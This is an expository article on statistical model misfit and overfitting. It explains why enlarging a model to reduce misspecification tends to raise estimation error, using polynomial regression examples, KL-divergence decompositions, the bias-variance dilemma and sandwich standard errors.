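# Model misfit and overfitting: why reducing one tends to worsen the other

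## What are misfit and overfitting?

Misfit and overfitting are two ways a statistical model can predict badly. A statistical model is a family of candidate explanations for some data. Each candidate assigns probabilities to what might happen next, and statistical inference uses the data to choose among the candidates or weigh them. Misfit occurs when the process that produced the data isn't in the family, so even the best candidate gets something wrong. Overfitting occurs when inference fits accidents of the particular sample (the noise) as though they were lasting features of the world. Both can occur in any model fitted to data, from a line through a scatter of points to a large neural network.

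Twelve points are enough to show both. Betancourt (2015), in *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison*, considers data in which each point has an x-value drawn evenly from the range −1 to 1 and a y-value that scatters around some curve, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The curve is either a fourth-degree polynomial,

$$y = c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2 + c_3x^3 + c_4x^4 + \text{noise},$$

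or just a constant, $y = c_0 + \text{noise}$.

Misfit occurs, for example, when the data come from the polynomial and the analyst fits a constant. The fit is a flat line through points that follow a curve, so the estimated noise has to increase to account for the curvature. Overfitting occurs in the reverse case, when the data come from the constant and the analyst fits the polynomial. The fitted curve bends to get closer to the twelve points, but since the truth is flat, every bend is a fit to noise. Betancourt analyzed each case with two methods, one frequentist and one Bayesian, and both methods went wrong in both cases.

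### The basic vocabulary

The *true process*, written $p^*$, is the unknown probability distribution that generates both the observed data and any future data. Betancourt takes no position on whether it is a fact about nature or only a description of what an observer can know, and the mathematics is the same either way.

A *model* is a set of candidate distributions,

$$M = \{\,p_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\,\},$$

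where $\theta$ is the list of numbers that tells one member from another. In the constant model $\theta$ has two entries, $c_0$ and $\sigma$. In the polynomial model it has six. Setting $c_1$ to $c_4$ to zero turns the polynomial into a constant, so the larger model contains the smaller one.

Frequentist statistics reserves probability for repeatable events such as measurements. It therefore can't spread probability over the members of a model, and to make a full prediction it has to pick one. An *estimator* is the rule that does the picking: it turns data $y$ into a chosen value $\hat\theta(y)$. The best-known rule is maximum likelihood,

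$$\hat\theta(y) = \arg\max_\theta \; p_\theta(y),$$

which picks the member under which the observed data were most probable. (With Gaussian noise, the curve this rule picks is the familiar least-squares fit.) The *plug-in predictive distribution* for a new observation $\tilde y$ is simply the chosen member, $q(\tilde y) = p_{\hat\theta(y)}(\tilde y)$.

Bayesian statistics allows probabilities over the members themselves. The analyst starts with a *prior* $p(\theta)$, which encodes what is known before the data arrive, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data into a *posterior*:

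$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)\,p(\theta)}{\int p_{\theta'}(y)\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

There is then no need to pick a winner. The *posterior predictive distribution* averages the predictions of all the members, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$q(\tilde y) = \int p_\theta(\tilde y)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta.$$

The Bayesian version of the twelve-point example also overfits despite its averaging, largely because of its prior. Betancourt's prior centred every coefficient on zero, but its standard deviation was about 32 times that of the noise, so it barely limited the bends in the curve. The example shows that a Bayesian analysis can overfit under a nearly uninformative prior, but not how it would have done under a tighter one.

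To say how bad a prediction is, one needs a score. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the prediction gave to what actually happened, $\log q(\tilde y)$. A forecaster who gave 50% to the event that occurred scores about −0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores about −4.6. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the average loss in log score from predicting with $q$ when $p^*$ generates the data:

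$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p^*}\big[\log p^*(\tilde y) - \log q(\tilde y)\big].$$

It is zero only when the prediction matches the true process exactly. Betancourt puts the true process first because the reverse order would average over the predicted distribution instead. A prediction that gave no probability to a region where real data fall would then not be penalized for it.

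We can't compute this divergence in practice because $p^*$ is unknown. But when we compare two predictions, the term $\log p^*(\tilde y)$ cancels, leaving the difference between their expected log scores. We can estimate this difference from fresh data, though Betancourt tried several estimates on these same examples and found them noisy. The divergence is meaningful only for comparisons, so no particular value counts as good enough.

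### How the two failures differ

Misfit, in symbols, is $p^* \notin M$. How much misfit there is depends on the *closest member*, the one with the smallest divergence from the true process:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

For the constant model facing polynomial data, one can work this out by hand. Let $V$ be the variance of the true curve's height over the range of $x$. The closest member is a level line at the curve's average height, with noise variance inflated from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + V$, and its divergence from the truth is

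$$\tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{V}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

per observation. If the curve varies as much as the noise does, that comes to about 0.35. The sample size appears nowhere in the formula. Twelve points or twelve million, the constant model can't get below this number, because the shortfall belongs to the model and was there before anyone collected any data.

A model can have the right curve and still misfit if it assumes the wrong distribution around that curve. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) gives the example of a regression whose noise has heavy tails, meaning that large deviations are more common than a Gaussian allows. An analyst who assumes Gaussian noise never recovers the true distribution, even from infinite data. The paper also repeats an example of a car approaching a fork in the road. The sensible steering directions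 are left and right, so the right prediction has two peaks. A model that permits only one peak predicts the average and steers between the lanes.

Unlike misfit, overfitting normally fades as the sample grows, because it comes from inferring the curve from limited data. When the analyst fits the polynomial to flat data, the model includes the true line, so misfit is zero. The fitted curve still strays from that line, and least-squares theory gives the average squared distance at the sampled x-values as $5\sigma^2/n$, or $\sigma^2/n$ for each of the five coefficients. That is $0.42\sigma^2$ with twelve points and $0.004\sigma^2$ with 1,200. This decline assumes that the model stays the same size. An analyst who adds terms as fast as new data arrive can keep overfitting indefinitely.

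A model can misfit and overfit at once. If the true curve has a sudden jump, no fourth-degree polynomial can match it, yet the five coefficients will still fit some of the noise in twelve points. Kato and colleagues describe this as two steps, from the truth to the closest member of the model, and from there to the fit obtained from the finite sample. Misfit and overfitting probably occur together in most cases. Betancourt starts from the statistician George Box's dictum that all models are wrong but some are useful, and expects the true process to lie inside the model rarely, if ever. On that view, pure overfitting, where the truth lies inside the model, occurs mostly in simulations.

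### Misspecification, underfitting and bias

*Misspecification* and *model mismatch* are other names for misfit. *Underfitting* is often used as a synonym too, but it means something different. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), distinguishes mismatch from underfitting by when each arises. Mismatch arises at design time, when the analyst chooses a family of models that doesn't contain the truth. Underfitting arises at run time, when the fitted result fails to capture the structure of the data, for whatever reason.

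A family that is too small is one such reason, but there are others, such as *regularisation*, a penalty or prior that makes inference prefer some members of the family to others that fit equally well. One common choice is to minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients $c_1$ to $c_4$. The polynomial model has no misfit on polynomial data, but if $\lambda$ is very large, the fitted curve is nearly flat and underfits badly. A model can also be misfit without underfitting the sample. A polynomial of degree eleven can pass exactly through any twelve points with different x-values, leaving no unexplained structure in the sample, but the model is still misfit if the true curve has a jump.

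The word *bias* causes more trouble. In its technical sense, it is the difference between an estimator's average result, over many imagined repetitions of the sampling, and the truth. Misfit can produce bias, but so can regularisation inside a good model, and overfitting need not involve any. The polynomial fitted to flat data is unbiased, because averaging the curves from thousands of fresh samples recovers the flat line. But the analyst has only one sample, and the curve fitted to it can be far from that line. Betancourt therefore uses the word in its everyday sense when writing that overfitting biases predictions away from the true process, meaning that the predictions are pulled to one side with these particular data.

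Even "approximation" is used for nearly opposite kinds of error. Bandeira and colleagues speak of approximation bias when a fitted model is too rigid, while Kato and colleagues use "approximation uncertainty" for the error that comes from having limited data.

### Two senses of "overfitting"

"Overfitting" has at least two common meanings. It can mean that a model's error is larger on new data than on the data used to fit it, or that a complicated model predicts worse than a simpler one. Yao (2023) distinguishes these meanings in a postscript to the post *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit*.

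The difference between the two errors is the *generalisation gap*. If $L$ measures the loss on a single prediction and $f$ is the fitted rule, the gap is

$$R(f) - \hat R_n(f), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big], \qquad \hat R_n(f) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Bandeira and colleagues warn against replacing $R$ with the error on a particular test set, which only estimates $R$. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, says that a rule $h$ overfits relative to a rival $h'$ when $h$ has the smaller error on the sample but the larger error on the population.

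The twelve-point example shows how far apart the two meanings are. Least-squares theory gives the average squared error on the twelve fitted points, and on fresh readings at the same x-values, for each pairing of fit and truth. ($V$ here is the variance of the true curve's height over those twelve x-values.)

| Fitted model | True process | Error on the fitted points | Error on fresh readings | Gap |
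|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | $0.92\sigma^2$ | $1.08\sigma^2$ | $0.17\sigma^2$ |
| Polynomial | Constant | $0.58\sigma^2$ | $1.42\sigma^2$ | $0.83\sigma^2$ |
| Constant | Polynomial | $0.92\sigma^2 + V$ | $1.08\sigma^2 + V$ | $0.17\sigma^2$ |
| Polynomial | Polynomial | $0.58\sigma^2$ | $1.42\sigma^2$ | $0.83\sigma^2$ |

The gap is positive in every row, including the first, where the analyst has done nothing wrong. Readers objected to Yao's usage for this reason, and Andrew Gelman (2023), in a reply under the same title, agreed that if a positive gap defines overfitting, all fitting is overfitting. Gelman doubted that the word has any general definition. One reader begged statisticians not to give it a technical meaning at odds with ordinary speech, as they had done with "significant".

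Misfit adds the same $V$ to the training error and the error on new data, so it doesn't change the gap between them. This is why the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats two high errors with a small gap as the sign of underfitting. It also notes that a large gap isn't always bad. The best deep-learning systems often do far better on their training data than on new data, and people ultimately care about the error on new data.

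The comparative meaning gives different results. When the truth is flat, the polynomial overfits because it does worse than the constant, 1.42 against 1.08. When the truth is curved, whether the same polynomial overfits depends on how large $V$ is. This meaning is closer to what most people have in mind, but it requires a second model to compare with and an agreed way of telling which of the two is simpler. *What is overfitting* (2021), an abstract for a philosophy talk, attributes some well-known puzzles to switching between the two meanings. Certain models fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, which looks paradoxical only to someone who expects simpler models to predict better.

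The term "overfitting" has other meanings too. Formánek (2025), in *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, collected six from statistics and machine learning. One of them, "model misspecified", is what this section calls misfit.

From here on, overfitting means that inference responds to noise in the sample, so that its predictions move away from the true process. This definition includes both a cause and a harm, whereas the gap is more of a symptom. Overfitting is a matter of degree, as misfit is. Even the constant fitted to flat data overfits slightly, because the average of twelve noisy readings differs from the true level by $\sigma^2/12$ in mean square, compared with $5\sigma^2/12$ for the polynomial.

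Betancourt calls misfit and overfitting "somewhat antagonistic" in practice. Making a model more complex to reduce misfit often leaves it more exposed to noise, and so to overfitting. The polynomial example fits this pattern, since the same four extra coefficients that prevent misfit when the truth is curved cause overfitting when it is flat. But one example with twelve points, two models and an almost flat prior can't establish a general rule, and "somewhat" and "often" allow for cases in which a larger model does no harm, or even reduces both problems.

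## Why does reducing misfit tend to increase overfitting?

A larger model contains more candidates, so its best candidate is at least as close to the true process as the smaller model's. But the analyst has to find that candidate with the same data, and each added coefficient makes this harder. The average error of a fitted model is exactly the sum of the best candidate's distance from the true process and the error in finding that candidate, so one can work out which effect is larger in a given case.

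### Misfit and estimation cost

Suppose an analyst fits a model to $n$ observations $y$ and predicts with the chosen member $p_{\hat\theta(y)}$. The KL divergence of that prediction depends on the sample, so take its average over all the samples that the true process might have produced. Adding and subtracting the divergence of the closest member $p_{\theta^*}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_{\hat\theta(y)})\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_{\theta^*})}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_{\hat\theta(y)}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_{\theta^*})\big]}_{\text{estimation cost}}.$$

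The *estimation error* is how much farther the fitted model is from the truth than the closest member of the model family. It can't be negative, because the fitted model is also a member of the family. For maximum likelihood without any penalty, it is a reasonable measure of overfitting, since noise in the sample pulls the fit away from the closest member.

Enlarging a model in a *nested* way means keeping every old member and adding new ones. Misfit can't rise, because the old member closest to the true process is still available. Misfit falls if some new member is closer, and otherwise stays the same.

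The estimation cost comes with no such guarantee, and it usually goes up. Commenges, Sayyareh and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating a difference between Kullback-Leibler risks by a normalized difference of AIC*, use a large-sample formula for maximum likelihood that they credit to a 1986 book by Linhart and Zucchini:

$$\text{estimation cost} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(I^{-1}J).$$

Here the matrix $I$ measures how sharply the expected log score drops with distance from the closest member, and the matrix $J$ measures how much the slope of the log score varies from one observation to the next. If the model contains the true process, the two matrices are equal and the trace is the number of parameters $p$. The loss from overfitting is then $p/2n$, or $1/2n$ per parameter.

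The formula underestimates overfitting in small samples. In the earlier example, the constant has two parameters, counting the noise level, and the fourth-degree polynomial has six. For twelve points of flat data, the formula puts overfitting at 0.08 for the constant and 0.25 for the polynomial. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise, with new readings at the same x-values, gives 0.13 and 0.86. Most of the difference for the polynomial arises because the fit absorbs some of the noise, so the analyst underestimates the noise level and makes predictions that are too narrow.

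### Least squares, step by step

For least squares, an exact result holds at any sample size, and its proof needs little more than Pythagoras's theorem. We hold the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ fixed, so new data have the same inputs but fresh noise. The data are $y = f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the list of true heights of the curve at those inputs and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation between points.

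A linear model with $k$ coefficients produces weighted sums of $k$ fixed columns of numbers. For the quartic, the columns hold the values of $1, x, x^2, x^3$ and $x^4$ at the sampled inputs. If no column is a linear combination of the others, the model's possible predictions at the $n$ sampled inputs form a flat $k$-dimensional surface in $n$-dimensional space.

1. Drop a perpendicular from $f$ to the surface. This splits the true curve into $f = m + r$, where $m$ is the closest curve in the model and $r$ is the signal that the model leaves out.
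2. Least squares drops a perpendicular from $y$ in the same way. Projection treats a sum piece by piece, so the fitted curve is $\hat f = m + P\varepsilon$, where $P\varepsilon$ is the part of the noise that lies along the surface.
3. The error of the fit is therefore $\hat f - f = P\varepsilon - r$. The two pieces are at right angles, so their squared lengths add: $\|\hat f - f\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \|P\varepsilon\|^2$.
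4. Pick $k$ perpendicular directions of unit length that span the surface. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$ along each of them, so the average of $\|P\varepsilon\|^2$ is $k\sigma^2$.

Dividing by $n$ gives the average squared error per point, over and above the noise in the new readings themselves:

$$\text{excess error} = \underbrace{\frac{\|r\|^2}{n}}_{\text{signal left out}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 k}{n}}_{\text{estimation cost}}.$$

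If the noise is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence per observation is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, so this split is the KL split in different units. Dividing $\sigma^2k/n$ by $2\sigma^2$ gives $k/2n$, which agrees with the large-sample formula.

The derivation doesn't assume that the model is right or that the noise is Gaussian. The estimation error also doesn't depend on how much signal the model leaves out, as *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) notes for fixed inputs in general, or on the true values of the coefficients. Estimating a coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the error even if its true value is zero.

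Adding a worthless term lowers the error on the fitted points by as much as it raises the error on new ones, as in the earlier table of fitted and fresh errors. In the sample, the analyst therefore sees only a small improvement.

### When does an extra term pay for itself?

Any polynomial can be rewritten so that its terms are at right angles to each other at the sampled inputs. The quadratic term, for example, then stands for whatever a parabola adds beyond the best straight line. Call the mean square of such a term, over the sampled inputs, its contribution $b$. Including the term reduces the left-out signal by $b$ and adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the estimation cost, so it helps on average only if

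$$b > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

A coefficient is worth estimating only if its true value is larger than its standard error. This threshold depends on the amount of data, so a real effect can be too small to be worth estimating. Commenges and colleagues reach the same conclusion in KL terms. By their formula, a smaller model that is false can have a lower expected risk than a larger one if the gap in misfit is below about $1/(2n)$ for each extra parameter.

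Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the true curve is a quartic whose terms of degree one to four contribute 1.0, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02. The excess errors are as follows.

| Degree fitted | Coefficients | Signal left out | Cost, $n=12$ | Total, $n=12$ | Cost, $n=120$ | Total, $n=120$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.083 | 1.463 | 0.008 | 1.388 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.167 | 0.547 | 0.017 | 0.397 |
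| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.250 | **0.330** | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.042 | **0.042** |

With twelve points, a term improves predictions only if its contribution exceeds 1/12, or 0.083. The linear and quadratic terms are well above this threshold, but the cubic and quartic terms are below it, so the quadratic model predicts better than the quartic even though the true function is a quartic. With 120 points the threshold drops to 0.008 and every term improves predictions. The cubic term starts to help at 17 points and the quartic term at 51.

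With twelve points, the quadratic is modestly better on average. Its expected squared error on a new reading, including the reading's own noise, is 1.33, against 1.42 for the quartic. If the noise is Gaussian, the quadratic fit is closer to the true curve than the quartic fit in about 62% of samples. With 120 points, the quartic is closer more than 99% of the time.

In *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019) fitted polynomials of degree one, three and ten to data simulated from the curve $2x - 10x^5 + 15x^{10}$ with noise variance 1. With 100 training points, the tenth-degree polynomial predicted worst, although it was the only one of the three that could represent the true curve. With 10,000 points, it predicted best.

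The direction agrees with the break-even rule, but I'd be wary of reading the 100-point result as a clean example of it.

The training inputs lay between 0 and 1, while the test inputs ran up to 1.2. Inside the training range, the best cubic misses a mean squared signal of about 0.33, and the seven extra coefficients of the tenth-degree model add only about 0.07 to the error, so the rule favours the larger model there. High-degree polynomials become inaccurate very quickly outside the range of their data, so the tenth-degree fit's poor test performance probably comes mostly from the test points beyond 1.

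### What "tends" depends on

The argument so far requires that the larger model contains the smaller one, that the analyst has the same data for both, and that the analyst picks the best-fitting member of each with no regularisation. A penalty or prior can make an extra coefficient add much less than $\sigma^2/n$ to the estimation error, and very large models can behave differently. Even without those complications, misfit and estimation error fall together in some ordinary cases.

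An analyst can reduce misfit without increasing overfitting by replacing the old model instead of extending it. A good scientific theory often makes this possible. Suppose that theory supplies the exact shape of the quartic curve above and leaves only its overall scale unknown. The new model has one coefficient and no misfit, so with twelve points its excess error is 0.083, all of it estimation error. The quadratic's excess error is 0.330, of which 0.08 is misfit and 0.25 is estimation error.

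More data can also reduce both misfit and overfitting if the analyst switches to a larger model. Moving from the quadratic at 12 points to the quartic at 120 removes the remaining misfit and cuts the estimation error from 0.25 to 0.042. If the analyst keeps the quadratic, the extra data reduce only the estimation error, and the 0.08 of misfit remains however many points are added.

The third case is an added term that carries a lot of signal, and here it matters whether new data arrive at the old inputs or at new ones. At the old inputs, a strong term lowers the total error but still adds its $\sigma^2/n$. With new random inputs the estimation cost has a different formula. For $d$ coefficients on Gaussian inputs, *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives it exactly, as long as $n > d+1$:

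$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

With five coefficients and twelve observations, this is 0.83 times the noise variance, twice the 0.42 for fixed inputs. With 120 observations, the two are almost the same, at 0.044 and 0.042. So the trade-off is worse when the model is large relative to the amount of data.

But random inputs also make left-out signal behave like extra noise. If the inputs are independent and Gaussian, and the missing ones contribute a mean square of $b$, then $\sigma^2 + b$ replaces $\sigma^2$ in the formula. Suppose there are 120 observations, the noise variance is 1, and a model with four inputs lacks a fifth whose contribution is 1. The estimation error is $2 \times 4/115$, or 0.070. Adding the fifth input removes the misfit and lowers the estimation error to $5/114$, or 0.044. If the fifth input's contribution were below about 0.26, adding it would raise the estimation error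 instead.

*Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets* (2026) gives a bound with the same structure for a different regression problem. Apart from a small allowance for unlucky samples, the error is at most $(1 + 4p/n)$ times the left-out signal, plus $4\sigma^2p/n$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. The left-out signal appears once as misfit and again, multiplied by $4p/n$, as added estimation error. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't show how large the added error is in practice.

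### The bias-variance dilemma

Statisticians knew of this tension long before machine learning researchers gave it its usual name. Ulf Grenander described it as an "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s, and by 1990 it was in a textbook by Hastie and Tibshirani. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) then brought it to neural network researchers.

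Their starting point is an identity. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the prediction at input $x$, which varies from one training sample to another, and let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - \mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

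This follows from adding and subtracting the average prediction inside the square on the left and expanding, since the cross term averages to zero. Bias has its technical sense here, and *variance* is how much individual predictions scatter around their own average.

Geman and colleagues argued that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They reasoned that a machine versatile enough to approximate almost any relationship must be sensitive to the peculiarities of its training data. They concluded that only a training set that grows without limit can remove both bias and variance, and that for hard problems such as general character recognition, a sufficiently large set "exists only in theory". They advised building the right structure into the machine beforehand. If the boundary between two classes is a sine wave, for instance, it helps to use periodic functions.

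They tested the idea by training the same method on many samples and measuring bias and variance directly. In one experiment, the task was to tell points above a sine wave from points below it, using 100 training points at a time. A nearest-neighbour method predicts by averaging the outcomes of the $k$ closest training points, so a smaller $k$ makes it more flexible. The best $k$ was two or three with clean labels, and eight or nine when they blurred the boundary so that labels became partly random. Small neural networks did best with 15 hidden units (the network's internal computing elements) on the clean task and with one on the blurred task. In both cases the best method was less flexible when the labels were noisier, as the break-even rule would suggest.

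A second experiment used 1,200 handwritten digits, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random. The nearest-neighbour method again traded bias against variance. The neural networks showed the tradeoff less clearly, because variance fell in the largest ones. Geman and colleagues attributed this to incomplete training and kept their general claim. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* disputes that explanation because the variance in their plot falls over roughly the last two thirds of the range of network sizes, which is too much to dismiss as an imperfection. Later evidence on large networks mostly supports this objection.

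The identity alone doesn't prove that reducing bias increases variance. It holds for nearly any method, including methods in which bias and variance fall together, because it doesn't require their sum to stay constant. The tradeoff is a separate claim about how bias and variance change with complexity. The derivation above proves it for least squares at fixed inputs, but other methods need their own proof or evidence.

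Learning theory supplied another argument for the same conclusion. Suppose an analyst chooses among $N$ prediction rules, with a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the rules satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log N + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_n(h)$ is the rule's error on the sample and $R(h)$ its error on new data. With 1,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is 0.064 for a hundred rules and 0.094 for a million. Searching more candidates leaves more room for one of them to fit by luck. But as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* points out, these are upper limits. They allow a large model to overfit badly without implying that it will, and showing that would take a lower limit.

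### How well do bias and variance match misfit and overfitting?

In least squares at fixed inputs, misfit corresponds exactly to squared bias, which is the left-out signal, and overfitting corresponds exactly to variance, which is $\sigma^2k/n$. This is probably why many writers use the two pairs of terms interchangeably. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, treats variance as the statistician's name for estimation error and bias as the name for approximation error, the distance from the truth to the best rule in the class.

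Outside that setting, misfit and estimation cost may not match bias and variance, because the first split uses the closest member of the model as its reference point and the second uses the average prediction. For instance, the bias that a strong penalty adds to a correct model counts entirely as estimation cost. The average prediction may not even belong to the model, since the average of several single-step functions with steps in different places usually has more than one step. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) splits squared error around the best predictor in the model and gets an exact sum when the model is a linear space, or a convex one with the best predictor in its interior. For other models it gives only an inequality.

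With nearest-neighbour methods, bias and misfit can differ greatly. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) simulated 100 training points with five inputs each and compared predictions at the old inputs with predictions at new ones. At the old inputs, bias was lowest for the most flexible method, $k=1$, as textbooks describe. At new inputs, making the method less flexible by raising $k$ from 1 towards 10 reduced both bias and variance.

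Averaging several neighbours can reduce bias at first. The closest training point to a new input is still some distance away, possibly all on one side, and the centre of several neighbours can be nearer. Averaging also blurs any curvature in the true function, so bias eventually rises again. Even without noise, an intermediate $k$ predicted best. This doesn't contradict the result for nested models, because changing $k$ doesn't expand or shrink a set of models that the analyst searches for the best fit. Curth argues that the familiar tradeoff applies to fixed inputs, and that it can fail here without a huge model or many dimensions.

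Misfit also includes errors other than bias in the fitted curve. In the earlier case of heavy-tailed noise, least squares can still recover the right curve on average, even though the model's noise distribution is wrong. The KL split counts that error as misfit, but the squared-error split leaves it out.

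## How do frequentist estimators go wrong?

A plug-in prediction uses a single member of the model, so it doesn't account for a quite different member that fits the twelve points almost as well. A frequentist can calculate how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, and usually reports this as a standard error, but the standard error doesn't widen the prediction. A poor choice of member therefore makes the forecast poor too.

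### What maximum likelihood finds when the model is wrong

If the true process lies outside the model, there is no right member to find. Maximum likelihood usually settles down anyway as data accumulate, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Divide the log-likelihood by $n$ and it becomes the average log score that a member earns on the sample. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value:

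$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(y_i) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p^*(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\theta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve $\theta$, so in a large sample the member with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest KL divergence, the closest member $\theta^*$. Peter Huber published the basic theory in 1967, and Halbert White developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). *Likelihood with an incorrect model* (Breheny, 2025) sets out the conditions it needs, mainly that the average log score converges uniformly across the model and that there is only one closest member.

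The closest member of the model family can be right about some things and wrong about others. In Breheny's example, the analyst fits a normal distribution to data from a gamma distribution with mean 4 and variance 4. The fit converges to the correct mean and variance, but it assigns probability 2.3% to values below zero, which a gamma variable never takes.

The closest member of a model can also describe most of the data poorly. Suppose 99% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% are recording errors, all equal to 20. The closest normal distribution has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 2.2, which matches neither group. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the log score falls without limit as the density given to an observation approaches zero, so a few remote points can move the closest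 member a long way.

In regression, the target also depends on where the analyst collects data. If we fit a straight line to $y = x^2$ by least squares with unlimited data, the slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. When $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the covariance and the variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the best line is $x - 1/6$. When $x$ is uniform on $[0,2]$, the covariance is 2/3 and the variance is 1/3, so the slope is 2 and the best line is $2x - 2/3$. Two research teams with a million observations each could study the same relationship over these two ranges and correctly calculate slopes of 1 and 2, both with tiny standard errors.

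Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that the least squares target depends on the distribution of $x$ if and only if the true average curve is nonlinear. They suggest this may explain some of the disagreements between studies found in meta-analyses. The amount of misfit also depends on the range of $x$. In the example, the line leaves out a mean squared signal of 1/180 on the short range and sixteen times that on the long one. The follow-up, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the idea to other kinds of regression and defines misspecification as the target's dependence on the distribution of $x$.

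If the true curve is a line, ordinary and weighted least squares converge to the same line and differ only in precision, but on the parabola they converge to different lines. For example, weighting each point on $[0,1]$ in proportion to $x$ gives $1.2x - 0.3$. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, conclude that under misspecification the choice of an estimator is also a choice of what to estimate.

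### Why the usual standard errors fail

The standard error that most software prints by default assumes that the model contains the true process. To see where the assumption enters, take a model with one parameter and let $z(y,\theta)$ be the slope of the log score, $\partial \log p_\theta(y)/\partial\theta$. At the maximum likelihood estimate the slopes sum to zero. Expanding around $\theta^*$ gives

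$$0 = \frac1n\sum_i z(y_i,\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\sum_i z(y_i,\theta^*) + (\hat\theta-\theta^*)\,\frac1n\sum_i z'(y_i,\theta^*).$$

In large samples the last average approaches a constant, $-I$, where $I$ measures how sharply the expected log score curves at its peak. Hence

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{I}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i z(y_i,\theta^*).$$

The average slope has mean zero, because $\theta^*$ is at the top of the expected log score. Its variance is $J/n$, where $J$ is the variance of a single slope. The variance of the estimate is therefore about $J/(nI^2)$, or with several parameters

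$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\, I^{-1} J\, I^{-1}.$$

This is the *sandwich covariance*, with $J$ as the filling. The matrices are the same two that set the large-sample estimation cost.

The usual variance formula, $I^{-1}/n$, is correct only if $J = I$. This equality holds when the data come from the model, because differentiating $\int p_\theta(y)\,dy = 1$ gives $\int z\,p_\theta\,dy = 0$, and differentiating again gives $\int z'p_\theta\,dy + \int z^2p_\theta\,dy = 0$, which is $J = I$. These averages are over $p_\theta$, so $I$ and $J$ can differ when the data come from another distribution.

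The Stanford lecture *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) shows how much the usual and sandwich standard errors can differ when an analyst fits an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$. The estimate of $\lambda$ is one over the sample mean $\bar y$. Its usual standard error is $1/(\bar y\sqrt n)$, and its sandwich standard error is $s/(\bar y^2\sqrt n)$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation, so the sandwich version is $s/\bar y$ times the usual one. Exponential data have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so the two agree. In Breheny's gamma data, the standard deviation is half the mean, so the usual standard error is twice as large as it should be. If the standard deviation were twice the mean, the usual standard error would be half as large as it should be.

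In regression, misfit creates sampling variation even when the data contain no noise. In the earlier example of fitting a line to perfect measurements of $y = x^2$ on $[0,1]$, each new sample has different inputs and so gives a slightly different line. With 100 observations, the standard error of the slope is 0.032 by the sandwich formula but 0.026 by the usual formula. The usual formula gives a smaller value because it treats the gap between curve and line as noise of constant size, when the gap is largest at the ends of the range, where points have the most leverage on the slope. The usual 95% interval would therefore contain the target slope of 1 in only about 88% of samples.

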